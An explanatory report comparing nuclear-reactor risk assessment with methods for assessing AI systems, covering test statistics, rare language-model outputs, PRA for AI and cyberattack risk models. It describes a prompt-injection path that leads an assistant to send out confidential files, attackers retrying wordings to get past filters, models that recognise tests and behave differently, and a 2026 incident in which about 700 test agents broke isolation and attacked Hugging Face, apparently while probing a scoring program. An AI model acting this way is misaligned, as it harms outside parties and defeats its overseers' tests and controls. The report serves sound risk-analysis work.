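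Britain's Sizewell B plant has two protection systems. According to Hansard (1989), the record of the British Parliament, the computer-based primary system was to protect against all faults, and a secondary system without computers was to protect against the more likely ones. Invented numbers can illustrate the reason. If the primary system fails once in 1,000 demands, it would fail to stop a fault that occurs once in 10,000 years only once in ten million years, so a second system would add little. It would fail to stop a fault that occurs every year once in 1,000 years. Adding an independent secondary system that also fails once in 1,000 demands would reduce that to once in a million years. Independence is easier to defend here than for the programs written by Knight and Leveson's students, because a system without software cannot contain the same programming error. Both designs could still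 be based on the same misunderstanding of how the reactor behaves.

Hansard's *Sizewell B* records that the inspectors would not consent to the use of the primary system's software until the operator had made an acceptable safety case. Part of the supporting evidence was statistical. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) reports that testers put the system through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claimed probability of failure per demand of 10⁻³. Supporting that claim with 99 percent confidence requires about 4,600 demands without a failure. If the software fails during this kind of test, engineers must correct it and restart the count.

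British nuclear inspectors have treated 10⁻⁴ as the lowest probability of failure per demand that anyone can justify for a computer-based safety system, however good the work. The Finnish regulator STUK required the probability that a reactor's rapid shutdown fails to be below 10⁻⁵ per demand. By the British standard, no one could justify that figure for a single computer-based system, so a designer would need a second, different system.

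Most regulators also consider more than test results. In the United States, according to NEI (2021), NRC guidance gives owners three ways to deal with a software fault that could disable redundant equipment: diversity within the system, testing, or other defensive measures. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, a group of regulators and their technical advisers from nine countries, holds that nobody can judge safety by testing the finished code alone. In *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), it asks for evidence about the product, the process that produced it, and the competence of the staff.

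The task force considers its positions applicable to machine learning too, but some of the evidence would be harder to supply. A reviewer of ordinary software can trace a written requirement to the lines of code that carry it out. Most of a learned system's behavior can't be traced to specific lines of code, and its developers can document the training data and procedure without being able to predict what the system will do with an unusual input. The argument then has to rely more on tests, although they can't support a stronger claim than before.

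### Scenario tests for automated vehicles

Vehicle regulators use something close to design-basis accidents. United Nations Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate a car on motorways while the driver does something else. Its tests include a stationary vehicle in the lane, a car ahead that brakes hard, and a car that cuts in from the next lane.

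For the cut-in, the 2020 text has an explicit acceptance criterion. Time to collision is the gap between the cars divided by the speed at which it is closing. If v is the closing speed in meters per second, and the other car's sideways movement has been visible for long enough, the system must avoid a crash whenever the time to collision as that car enters the lane exceeds

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds.

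The first term allows for braking at 6 meters per second squared, and the second for a delay before the brakes take hold. At a closing speed of 10 meters per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 meters. The system therefore has to avoid hitting a car that cuts in 13 meters ahead, but not one that cuts in 10 meters ahead.

This test resembles the 2,200°F cladding limit. The regulator chooses the event in advance, its frequency plays no part in the test, and anyone with a test track can repeat the test. Both rely on the bounding argument that a system which handles the hard case will handle easier ones.

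That argument is weaker for learned systems than for pipes. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that digital systems can respond abruptly to small changes in input, and that they usually fail because of an unusual combination of circumstances rather than too much of one identifiable stress. A lane keeping system may brake in time for a gray van at 13 meters and fail to recognize an empty car transporter at 30 meters in low sun. The second case is easier according to the formula. Testing more gaps and speeds would not find the problem, because the formula doesn't measure what makes the second case difficult.

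Another drawback of a fixed list is that developers who know it in advance can train the system until it passes those cases, which makes the pass weaker evidence of how the system will handle others. Regulation 157 partly allows for this by also requiring an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety. Fixed tests remain useful for catching gross defects, and a system that fails one should clearly not be on the road.

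### How many miles are enough?

Driving on real roads avoids the need to choose scenarios. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how much of it would be necessary. Americans then suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the zero-failure bound is

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

Their other calculations allow for failures. For instance, estimating a rate to within 20 percent takes about 96 events, because the relative uncertainty in a count shrinks only with the square root of the count.

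| What the developer wants to show with 95 percent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20 percent, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human rate, if it is really 20 percent lower (80 percent chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

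A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12, 400 and 500 years to cover the distances in the first column. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by driving them before release. Commercial fleets have since become much larger. A fleet of 5,000 cars would cover the first distance in three months and the last in ten years, so whether their conclusion still holds depends on which claim a developer wants to make. Those cars would also be carrying passengers while the evidence accumulated.

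The largest body of published evidence concerns Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas. They reported 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries. The second figure is less certain because it is based on only a few Waymo crashes. By Waymo's count, its cars had driven 127 million driverless miles by September 2025.

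At the human rates in Kalra and Paddock's report, driving that distance would result in about 98 reported injuries and 1.4 deaths. A large reduction in injuries is therefore easy to see. A record with no deaths would have been weak evidence, since human drivers would have about a 25 percent chance of the same result.

It isn't always clear which deaths to count, either. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo taxi, and a person died. The taxi was not at fault, but the human death rate also includes deaths in crashes involving blameless drivers. Counting this death raises the first figure in the table to about 435 million miles. The national death rate is also an imperfect benchmark, because it includes motorways, rural roads and motorcycles, whereas robotaxis have driven mostly on city streets.

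### Accelerated testing and the distribution behind it

Most miles are uneventful, so developers use simulators to concentrate on the dangerous ones. The mathematical basis is importance sampling. Let f(x) be the probability of scenario x on real roads, and g(x) its probability in the simulator, which the tester deliberately shifts toward hard cases. The tester runs n scenarios drawn from g and gives each failure a weight that undoes the shift:

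estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum of f(x)/g(x) over the failures.

Suppose that one cut-in in 100,000 is extremely close, and that the car crashes in 1 percent of those and in none of the others. The true crash rate is 10⁻⁷ per cut-in, and ordinary sampling would need about a billion cut-ins to produce 100 crashes. A tester who simulates only the extremely close ones and gives each crash a weight of 10⁻⁵ needs 10,000 cut-ins, which is fewer by a factor of 100,000.

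The weights depend on f, which testers have to estimate from traffic records. If close cut-ins really make up one in 10,000, the true rate is 10⁻⁶ and the estimate is ten times too low, even though every simulation was correct. The statistical uncertainty from 100 crashes is only about 20 percent either way, but that range doesn't include the error in f, and running more simulations narrows the range without correcting the error. The estimate also excludes any kind of scenario that the tester didn't consider, however dangerous, which is the completeness problem again.

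Bishop and Povyakalo worked out the effect of such errors on the zero-failure bound for protection systems. If a kind of demand makes up a fraction p̂ of the tests but a fraction p of real use, the bound can grow by a factor of up to about

p / p̂,

for whichever kind has the largest ratio. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests of five kinds, which gives a 95 percent bound of 0.001. Only six of the tests are of the rarest kind. If that kind turns out to make up 10.2 percent of real demands instead of 0.2 percent, the bound rises to 0.040. The system hasn't changed, but six tests are very little evidence about a tenth of its work.

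They also propose a remedy that needs few extra tests. Adding 300 tests of the rare kind limits the worst-case bound to 0.0022, and adding 300 of every kind keeps it at 0.001. This requires the tester to have already listed the rare kind and to have some idea of how common it could become.

### Rare outputs of language models

A language model writes text one piece at a time, picking each piece at random according to probabilities it has calculated. A tester with access to those probabilities can calculate the probability of a given harmful answer without waiting for it to appear. Even if none of 1,000 test questions produces a harmful answer, the tester may find that one question has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so.

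Jones and colleagues used this property in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They calculated the probability p that each question in a sample would produce the unwanted behavior, and studied how the highest values grew as the sample got larger. Extreme value theory suggests that if u = −ln(p), the smallest u in a sample often shrinks by about the same factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold.

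With invented numbers, suppose the worst of 100 questions has u = 20, or a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the worst of 1,000 has u = 15, or 3 × 10⁻⁷. Each tenfold increase then multiplies u by 0.75. For a million questions, the forecast is

u = 15 × 0.75³ = 6.3,

which is a probability of about 1 in 560. A behavior that looked practically impossible in the test would be likely to appear in use, since people may ask the worst question more than once. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict the appearance of behaviors such as help with dangerous chemistry across up to three powers of ten in the number of questions.

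The forecast fails if the tail changes shape beyond the sample. Suppose one user in 100,000 knows a trick that gets a harmful answer half the time. A test of 1,000 ordinary questions has about a 1 percent chance of including the trick, so the fitted line will almost certainly not reflect it, but a million users will make about ten such attempts. People who find the trick also share it, so the questions that cause failures become more common, which does not happen with pipe failures or earthquakes.

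In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton tried to estimate how often small models would produce particular outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Importance sampling did better than a method that extrapolated from the model's internal activity, and both did better than plain sampling. But Wu and Hilton specified the distribution of inputs exactly, which nobody can do for the questions the public will ask.

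### When the software or its use changes

Each of these calculations applies to one version of a system in a particular use. Littlewood and Strigini noted that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it could be than the old one. They saw no way to be confident in a repair except to run the new version for a long time without a failure.

A developer who pools 127 million miles from many software versions assumes that no update made the system less safe. If the current version has driven only 10 million of those miles without a serious injury, its own record shows only that such injuries happen less than once in about 3.3 million miles. Discarding all the earlier miles would be too strict, because most of the system usually stays the same between versions. It is harder to tell how much of a learned system stays the same, because retraining can alter its response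 to inputs unrelated to the intended change.

Suppose a system has passed three million trials, which puts its failure rate below 10⁻⁶, and an update has a 1 percent chance of adding a fault that shows up once in 1,000 trials. That possibility alone contributes

0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵

to the expected failure rate, ten times the old bound. Another 3,000 clean trials would reduce the chance that the fault is present to about 0.05 percent and its contribution to 5 × 10⁻⁷. A developer who makes an update every week would have to repeat those trials every week. The trials would also have to resemble the system's current use, and a taxi service that expands from Phoenix to a city with snow has changed its use without changing any software.

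## Applying probabilistic risk assessment to AI systems, 2024 to 2026

Testing can show how often a learned system fails at a task that testers can repeat, but not how often someone will use an AI model to help attack a power grid, because that also depends on the attackers, the defenders and the grid. Some researchers have therefore returned to the method of the Reactor Safety Study, dividing the route to a harm into steps, estimating the probability of each, and combining the estimates.

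### Listing hazards without a reactor core

In April 2025 four researchers at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment published a general method of this kind and a spreadsheet for carrying it out. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, call it "PRA for AI". An assessor starts by recording what the system is, what safeguards it has and what period the assessment covers. The assessor then works through a list of the system's features in four categories:

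- capabilities, such as planning;
- domain knowledge, such as biochemistry;
- affordances, meaning the tools and access the system has, such as an internet connection;
- impact domains, meaning the people, institutions and natural systems it could harm.

The assessor imagines each feature in turn at the highest level plausible for this system, with the others unchanged, and asks what new harm becomes possible. For example, a model with extensive knowledge of software vulnerabilities but no internet connection can only advise a human attacker, but with a connection it might be able to carry out the attack itself. More thorough assessments also cover pairs of features that are dangerous only together.

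For every feature, the assessor considers harm from incompetence, where the system fails at something people wanted, and harm from competence, where it succeeds at something they did not want. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause the larger harms. Reactor analysts seldom have to consider harm from competence, because a component such as a pump is dangerous mainly when it fails.

Rasmussen's group could start its search from the radioactive material in the plant, but assessors of a general-purpose AI system have no equivalent starting point. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm, and they offer the most detailed entries in their list as examples for assessors to add to. The list makes assessors less likely to study only the dangers already in the news, but finishing it is not evidence that they have found every danger.

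### From a path to a score

The assessor next traces how each hazard could lead to harm, working forward from the system's features, as in an event tree, and backward from the harm, as in a fault tree. Suppose a company's AI assistant answers questions by searching internal documents. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions, the assistant adds it to its library, and weeks later it retrieves the document to answer an employee's question. The assistant then follows the instructions and sends confidential files to the attacker. Some harms can also spread across organizations. If many hospitals adopt similar diagnostic models, the same bias can harm the same group of patients in all of them.

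For a path that involves misuse, the assessor might estimate

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if misused).

With invented values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, the result is 0.015, or about 1 in 67. The last value might come from a red team, a group that attacks a system in order to find its weaknesses, which got past the safety filter in 30 percent of its attempts. But that is the rate for a single attempt. An attacker who can make ten independent attempts will get through at least once with probability

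1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 0.97,

and the chance of harm rises to about 1 in 21. Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to consider how many opportunities each step offers, and here that matters more than measuring the 30 percent accurately.

The assessor chooses one of nine likelihood bands, from above 1 in 10 to below one in a trillion, rather than reporting 1 in 21. Severity has six levels, from marginal harm to global catastrophe, and a fixed table converts each pair of likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9. The bands are wide because Wisakanto and colleagues consider it misleading to give a precise probability for an unprecedented event. The assessor also records the assumptions, the evidence and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong, so that someone else can check the reasoning. The Lewis panel had found the reasoning in the Reactor Safety Study very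 hard to check.

The spreadsheet then produces a report card showing the highest risk level found for each group of features and for the whole system. This prevents a severe scenario from being averaged away, but it hides how many scenarios there are. Ten unrelated scenarios that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the same harm have a combined chance of about 1 in 100, yet the report card shows the same level for all ten as for one. Core damage frequency avoids this problem because it is a sum. The method also errs in the other direction, because team members who still disagree after comparing their reasons use the highest estimate. This makes disputed risks look larger relative to undisputed ones.

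Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that another team might not reproduce an assessment's results. When they described the spreadsheet, it was still an early version in its first user tests. A useful next test would have several teams assess the same system separately and compare the risk levels they assign.

### Turning benchmark scores into dollars

A narrower project produced actual figures for the damage from cyberattacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each kind,

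expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success.

Suppose that 100 groups each attack 20 small companies a year, that 5 percent of the attacks succeed, and that each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises the figures to 150 groups, 30 attacks per group, an 8 percent success rate and $220,000 per success, the expected damage is about $79 million. No figure rose by more than 60 percent, but the total nearly quadrupled. Errors multiply in the same way, so if each of the four estimates is double the true value, the result is 16 times the true value.

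An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, such as getting into the network, running a program there and stealing the data. Murray and colleagues took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods. They considered drawing an attack tree, the equivalent of a fault tree, for a typical company network, but decided against it because networks differ too much, there is little data about any particular design, and experts would have had to supply too many numbers. Using broad steps made the work manageable, but a model built from them can't reveal a hidden dependency like a battery shared by two cooling systems.

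The team first used police, government and industry data to estimate the damage attackers would cause without useful AI. To estimate the effect of AI, they used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. The team ranked the problems by difficulty and asked experts how each figure in the model would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve problems up to a given difficulty.

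Nine of the 43 experts invited did this for ransomware attacks on small companies. Each estimated ten figures at five levels of difficulty, 50 estimates in all, and revised them after a group discussion. Because this took too long to repeat for the other eight kinds of attack, the team asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked for implausible results. A computer then combined the estimates by Monte Carlo sampling, as in 1975. It took all the values in each trial from a single expert, so that an expert's pessimism about one step carried over to the rest.

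### How much to trust the cyberattack estimates

In seven of the nine models, AI at the level of October 2025 raised the expected damage, and an AI system able to solve every problem in both benchmarks raised it further. The largest increase was in amateur phishing, because the language model estimated that AI already helped criminals collect information about victims and write convincing messages. But neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so the benchmark scores provide the least evidence for the largest predicted increase.

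In the other two models, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI seemed to reduce the damage. One explanation in the language model's output was that unreliable tools might slow skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The original estimates included a small chance of very high values, which raised the average. The language model often gave a narrower and more even range, so the average fell even when the best guess hardly changed. Readers of the Reactor Safety Study faced a similar difficulty, because medians leave out the effect of rare high values.

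The team could compare human and simulated experts on the ransomware model for small companies. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70 percent lower, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times theirs. Some answers were plainly mistaken. One human gave a figure that was a third of the estimate without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that estimate. The language model sometimes predicted less damage from a system that could solve harder problems.

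Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts can identify which figure they disagree about.

### What the 2026 workshop left unsolved

Regulators have begun to ask for risk modeling before anyone has settled how to do it. Developers who follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must model severe risks with "state of the art" methods, a term the code does not define. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists what such methods still lack, drawing on a workshop of 22 experts. Several researchers from the two projects above co-wrote it, so the list is partly a criticism of their own work.

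A lack of data is one of the main problems. A benchmark can show what a model can do, but not how often people will use it to cause harm. Records of real incidents rarely show which AI tools an attacker used or how much they helped. As attackers begin to use AI routinely, it will also become harder to tell how much damage they would have done without it.

Another gap is that most current risk models treat their uncertain figures as independent with little justification, according to Jackson and colleagues. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software, for example, is probably also good at hiding it. A model with five uncertain figures has ten pairs that might be connected, and one with ten figures has 45.

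Suppose an attack has five steps, and an analyst thinks it equally likely that the attacker's AI is strong or weak. With a strong one each step succeeds 60 percent of the time, and with a weak one 20 percent, for an average of 40 percent. Multiplying the averages gives

0.4⁵ = 0.010,

but the correct probability is

(0.6⁵ + 0.2⁵) / 2 = 0.039,

nearly four times higher. Murray and colleagues reduced this error by asking for estimates at a stated benchmark score, which partly fixes how strong the AI is. Skills that the benchmark doesn't measure can still rise and fall together.

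Risk assessments of AI systems are also incomplete, because analysts can model only some of the possible scenarios. Workshop participants therefore thought that many current estimates are lower bounds. Such an estimate can show that a risk is too high or which modeled scenario matters most, but not that the total risk is below a limit, which a developer would need to show to argue that a system is safe.

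Validating the risk models may be the hardest problem to solve. The catastrophes that analysts want to prevent haven't happened, and near misses are poorly documented. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing individual steps of a risk model instead. Researchers could give some inexperienced hackers access to an AI system, give others none, and compare the difference in the two groups' success with the risk model's prediction. This would check one of the factors multiplied to estimate risk, but would provide no evidence about the number of attackers or the damage they do.

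The workshop participants expected the field to need several risk models of the same danger. If models with different assumptions rank safeguards in the same order, their agreement is useful even when their estimates of total risk differ. The NRC took a similar view in 1979, allowing comparisons but distrusting the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of overall risk. Agreement means less if the figures in all the models come from the same experts or the same language model.

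### Safety frameworks as a fixed list

AI companies mostly manage severe risks with a method closer to design-basis analysis than to probabilistic risk assessment. A company lists a few dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. If tests show that a model has crossed a threshold, the company must add safeguards. An early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compared three such policies. All three included conditions for halting development if the safeguards were inadequate, and tests meant to bring out a model's full abilities. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that its policy, the Preparedness Framework, remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

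The list of capabilities resembles the AEC's list of accidents. Experts choose what goes on it, usually without stating a frequency, and outsiders can compare a test result with the threshold if the company publishes both. Both lists share a weakness, because a danger that isn't listed gets no analysis.

But a capability threshold differs from an acceptance criterion because it applies to the danger before protection. The 2,200°F limit applies to a reactor with its emergency cooling working, so meeting it is evidence that the protection is good enough. A capability threshold is more like a rule that any reactor above a certain power must have a containment, with no test of how strong the containment is. Murray and colleagues criticize current practice because companies don't measure the risk itself, so they can't tell how much a safeguard reduces it or whether it is sufficient.

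The tests also err in the opposite direction from a conservative LOCA analysis, because a tester who fails to get a dangerous answer from a model may not have found the right way to ask. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that such tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, whereas a worst-case argument needs an upper bound. A company can add a margin by setting its threshold below the level that worries it, but must then judge how much the tests might have missed.

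According to Jackson and colleagues, California's 2025 law on advanced AI defines catastrophic risk by events that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. This definition is incomplete because it sets a threshold for severity but none for frequency. The NRC's 1986 safety goals set both, and Farmer's curve had earlier related the two.

### What a safety case would add

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the practice comes from safety-critical industries, and British inspectors required one for the software at Sizewell B. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of advanced AI should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

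A safety case would fill the gap that capability thresholds leave, because the developer has to argue that the safeguards are sufficient. Suppose a company's model can find serious software vulnerabilities. Under a threshold rule, the company installs a filter and a monitoring system. In a safety case, it also has to show how often the filter fails, why the monitor would catch what the filter misses, and what would happen if both failed. Some companies had moved in this direction by 2025. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025) quotes a passage in which Anthropic promised an "affirmative case" that would identify the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels.

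Wisakanto and colleagues see two weaknesses in safety cases. A developer can define the intended use so narrowly that it excludes the worst risks, and one false claim can invalidate the whole argument. Risk models can help with both. A broad search for hazards shows what the developer left out, and assigning a probability to each claim shows which claims the conclusion depends on most. Jackson and colleagues likewise think that risk models should supply evidence for safety cases, not replace them. Risk models would then play a role similar to the one they play in the NRC's risk-informed decisions.

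### Reactors and learned systems compared

| Feature | Reactor | Learned system |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Pumps, valves and cables with defined jobs | A trained network whose parts have no clear separate jobs, surrounded by filters, monitors and access controls that do |
| Failure data | Decades of records for similar parts | Cheap, plentiful tests of common errors, but very few records of severe harm |
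| Independence | Separate rooms, power supplies and manufacturers can limit shared causes | Models often have training data, methods or a developer in common |
| Stability of design | Slow changes under a license | New training or a new tool can change behavior quickly |
| Physical limits | The fuel's radioactive content and decay heat limit the accident | No comparable limit for a general-purpose system with wide access |
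| Adversaries | The Reactor Safety Study left out sabotage | Deliberate misuse is one of the main routes to harm |
| Behavior under test | A valve can't recognize a test | A model may recognize a test and behave differently |
| Completeness | A very large release requires melted fuel | No single condition comes before every severe harm |

A fault tree breaks a system down into parts simple enough to have failure records. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that analysts can't divide a modern AI model this way, despite much research into what happens inside such models. But a developer can draw a fault tree for the system around the model. If a harmful action requires the model to attempt it, a filter to miss it and a human reviewer to approve it, the analyst can treat the model as one component and study how the others fail. In the most pessimistic version, the analyst assumes the model always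 attempts the action, much as the AEC assumed that the pipe had already broken.

A developer can also limit an AI system in some of the ways that physics limits a reactor, by restricting what the system can do. A model that can only label X-rays and has no connection to other systems can do limited harm however badly it behaves, unlike a general-purpose assistant that can send messages, write programs and spend money. Analysts are most likely to produce a complete list of accidents when the system has few ways to act.

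A filter's error rate on randomly chosen requests doesn't predict how often an attacker will get past it, because the attacker can search for a failure and repeat it. Suppose a filter misses one in 10,000 wordings of a harmful request. Someone who tries one wording at random will almost always fail. An attacker who uses a program to try 10,000 wordings has about a 63 percent chance of finding one that works, and can then use it every time.

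Nuclear analysts have had little reason to study equipment that behaves differently because it is being tested. A relief valve may pass its test and then stick in an emergency, but only because the conditions differ. Wisakanto and colleagues and the workshop participants worried that AI models can detect when someone is evaluating them. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests without a harmful action. This would normally show, with 95 percent confidence, that its failure rate is at most one in 1,000. But if the model recognized 99 percent of the tests and behaved well for that reason, only 30 tests provide evidence about its ordinary behavior, and the upper bound rises to one in 10. The tester doesn't know how many tests the model recognized, so the number of useful tests could be 3,000, 30 or zero.

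AI systems are easier to assess than reactors in some ways. A developer can copy a model exactly, run it on thousands of computers and record everything it does, which nobody can do with a power plant. When failures are fairly common and the test conditions are realistic, developers can collect in an afternoon the kind of data that took nuclear engineers decades.

### Two detectors that miss the same cases

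Suppose a developer uses two detectors to catch requests for help with malicious software. Both are learned systems, the developer trained them on overlapping data, and each misses 1 harmful request in 100. If their misses are independent, both miss

0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴

of the harmful requests. Now suppose that a tenth of each detector's misses are requests that the other is also certain to miss, perhaps because the training data had no examples in that language. By the beta-factor model, they both miss

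0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 1.1 × 10⁻³.

Out of a million harmful requests, about 1,080 get past both detectors instead of 100. Adding a third detector with the same gap in its training would still let about 1,000 through. The developer would do better to add training examples in the missing language, or to restrict what the main model can do after a request gets through.

Real models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. These results show a strong correlation but don't give a value for β, which depends on how often one model is wrong when the other is. The simulated experts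 in the cyberattack study may be another example, since their estimates varied less than the human experts' did. Murray and colleagues thought this could reflect real agreement or a lack of diversity among five simulated experts produced by a single model.

The developer in the example can measure β instead of guessing it, by running both detectors on the same 10,000 harmful requests. Both detectors should miss about 11 of the same requests if a tenth of their misses are shared, and about one if the misses are independent. This test is practical because each detector fails fairly often. For two shutdown systems that each fail once in 100,000 demands, the same test would need about ten million trials. The measured β may still be too low for real use, because attackers look for requests that both detectors miss and tell others when they find them.

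### The Hugging Face incident as a precursor

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. OpenAI dated the attack to July 11–13 in a technical report in August. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents had probably carried it out.

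In the terms of PRA for AI, this was mainly harm from competence, because the agents succeeded at an attack that nobody wanted. The agents also did not act independently, so an analyst who had treated the 1,200 agents as separate systems, each with a small chance of attacking an outside company, would have badly underestimated the chance that hundreds would do so together.

A useful report, modeled on the nuclear precursor program, would describe the task, the model version, and the tools and network access the model had. It would list the barriers that should have stopped the attack, the order in which they failed, and any cause the failures shared. It would also record which barriers held, who noticed the attack, and how long that took. Here at least a week passed between the start of the attack and OpenAI's finding about its own agents, a delay that matters for any safety argument that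 relies on people to stop an agent in time.

A report also needs the number of similar tests that ended without trouble, because a frequency requires a denominator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an incident like this one had a 2 percent chance of becoming a catastrophe, and that developers had run 10,000 comparable tests. The contribution to the frequency of a catastrophe is

0.02 / 10,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per test.

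The analyst should count one incident, not 700, for the same reason that the three melted cores at Fukushima count as one accident. The 2 percent is the hardest number to defend, because few developers have published anything comparable to the event trees of remaining safety systems that Minarick and Kukielka used to estimate theirs.

The term "accident" also needs a careful definition. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI assesses severe risks from models it has deployed externally, and from internal use in some cases where a model might get around oversight. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, so a reporting system that covered only products already on sale would have missed it.

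Companies may not want to report such events because reports can lead to lawsuits and bad publicity. Jackson and colleagues recommend legal protection for reports made in good faith and a neutral organization to collect them. The workshop participants based this idea on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because airlines were reluctant to give such information directly to their regulator. Reports must also reach the people who need them. The warning from Davis-Besse had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

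### Would numbers help or mislead?

Some workshop participants doubted that detailed risk models are worth building with current data. Adding steps can make a model look more accurate even though its result depends on guesses, and a small change in one guess can reverse the conclusion. People also tend to remember a number and forget the warnings that came with it, as they did with the Reactor Safety Study's Executive Summary. A developer under commercial pressure could quote a low estimate and leave out the range.

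Supporters of numerical estimates reply that companies already make these judgments but don't write them down. When two experts both call an attack "unlikely", one may mean 1 in 10 and the other 1 in 10,000, and they may never find out that they disagree. Jackson and colleagues point to the phrase "meaningful uplift", which is common in rules about biological weapons. The phrase identifies a real concern, but two evaluators can apply it to the same test results and reach opposite conclusions. Wisakanto and colleagues add that waiting for better evidence is also a decision, and could mean waiting until a catastrophe happens.

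An invented example shows what both sides are worried about. A safeguard costs $1 million a year and would prevent an accident costing $1 billion, so on average it pays for itself if the annual chance of the accident is above 1 in 1,000. An analyst puts that chance between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. The range's geometric mean is about 1 in 3,200, which suggests that the safeguard isn't worth buying. But if the ends of the range are the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution, the mean is nearly 3 in 1,000, which suggests that the safeguard is worth buying.

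A company that published only "1 in 3,200" would mislead its readers, as the critics fear, but writing "the risk is low" instead would hide the same uncertainty and prevent anyone from checking the reasoning. If the company publishes the whole range and the calculation, outsiders can see that the decision depends on how likely the highest values are, and they can ask for evidence about those values.
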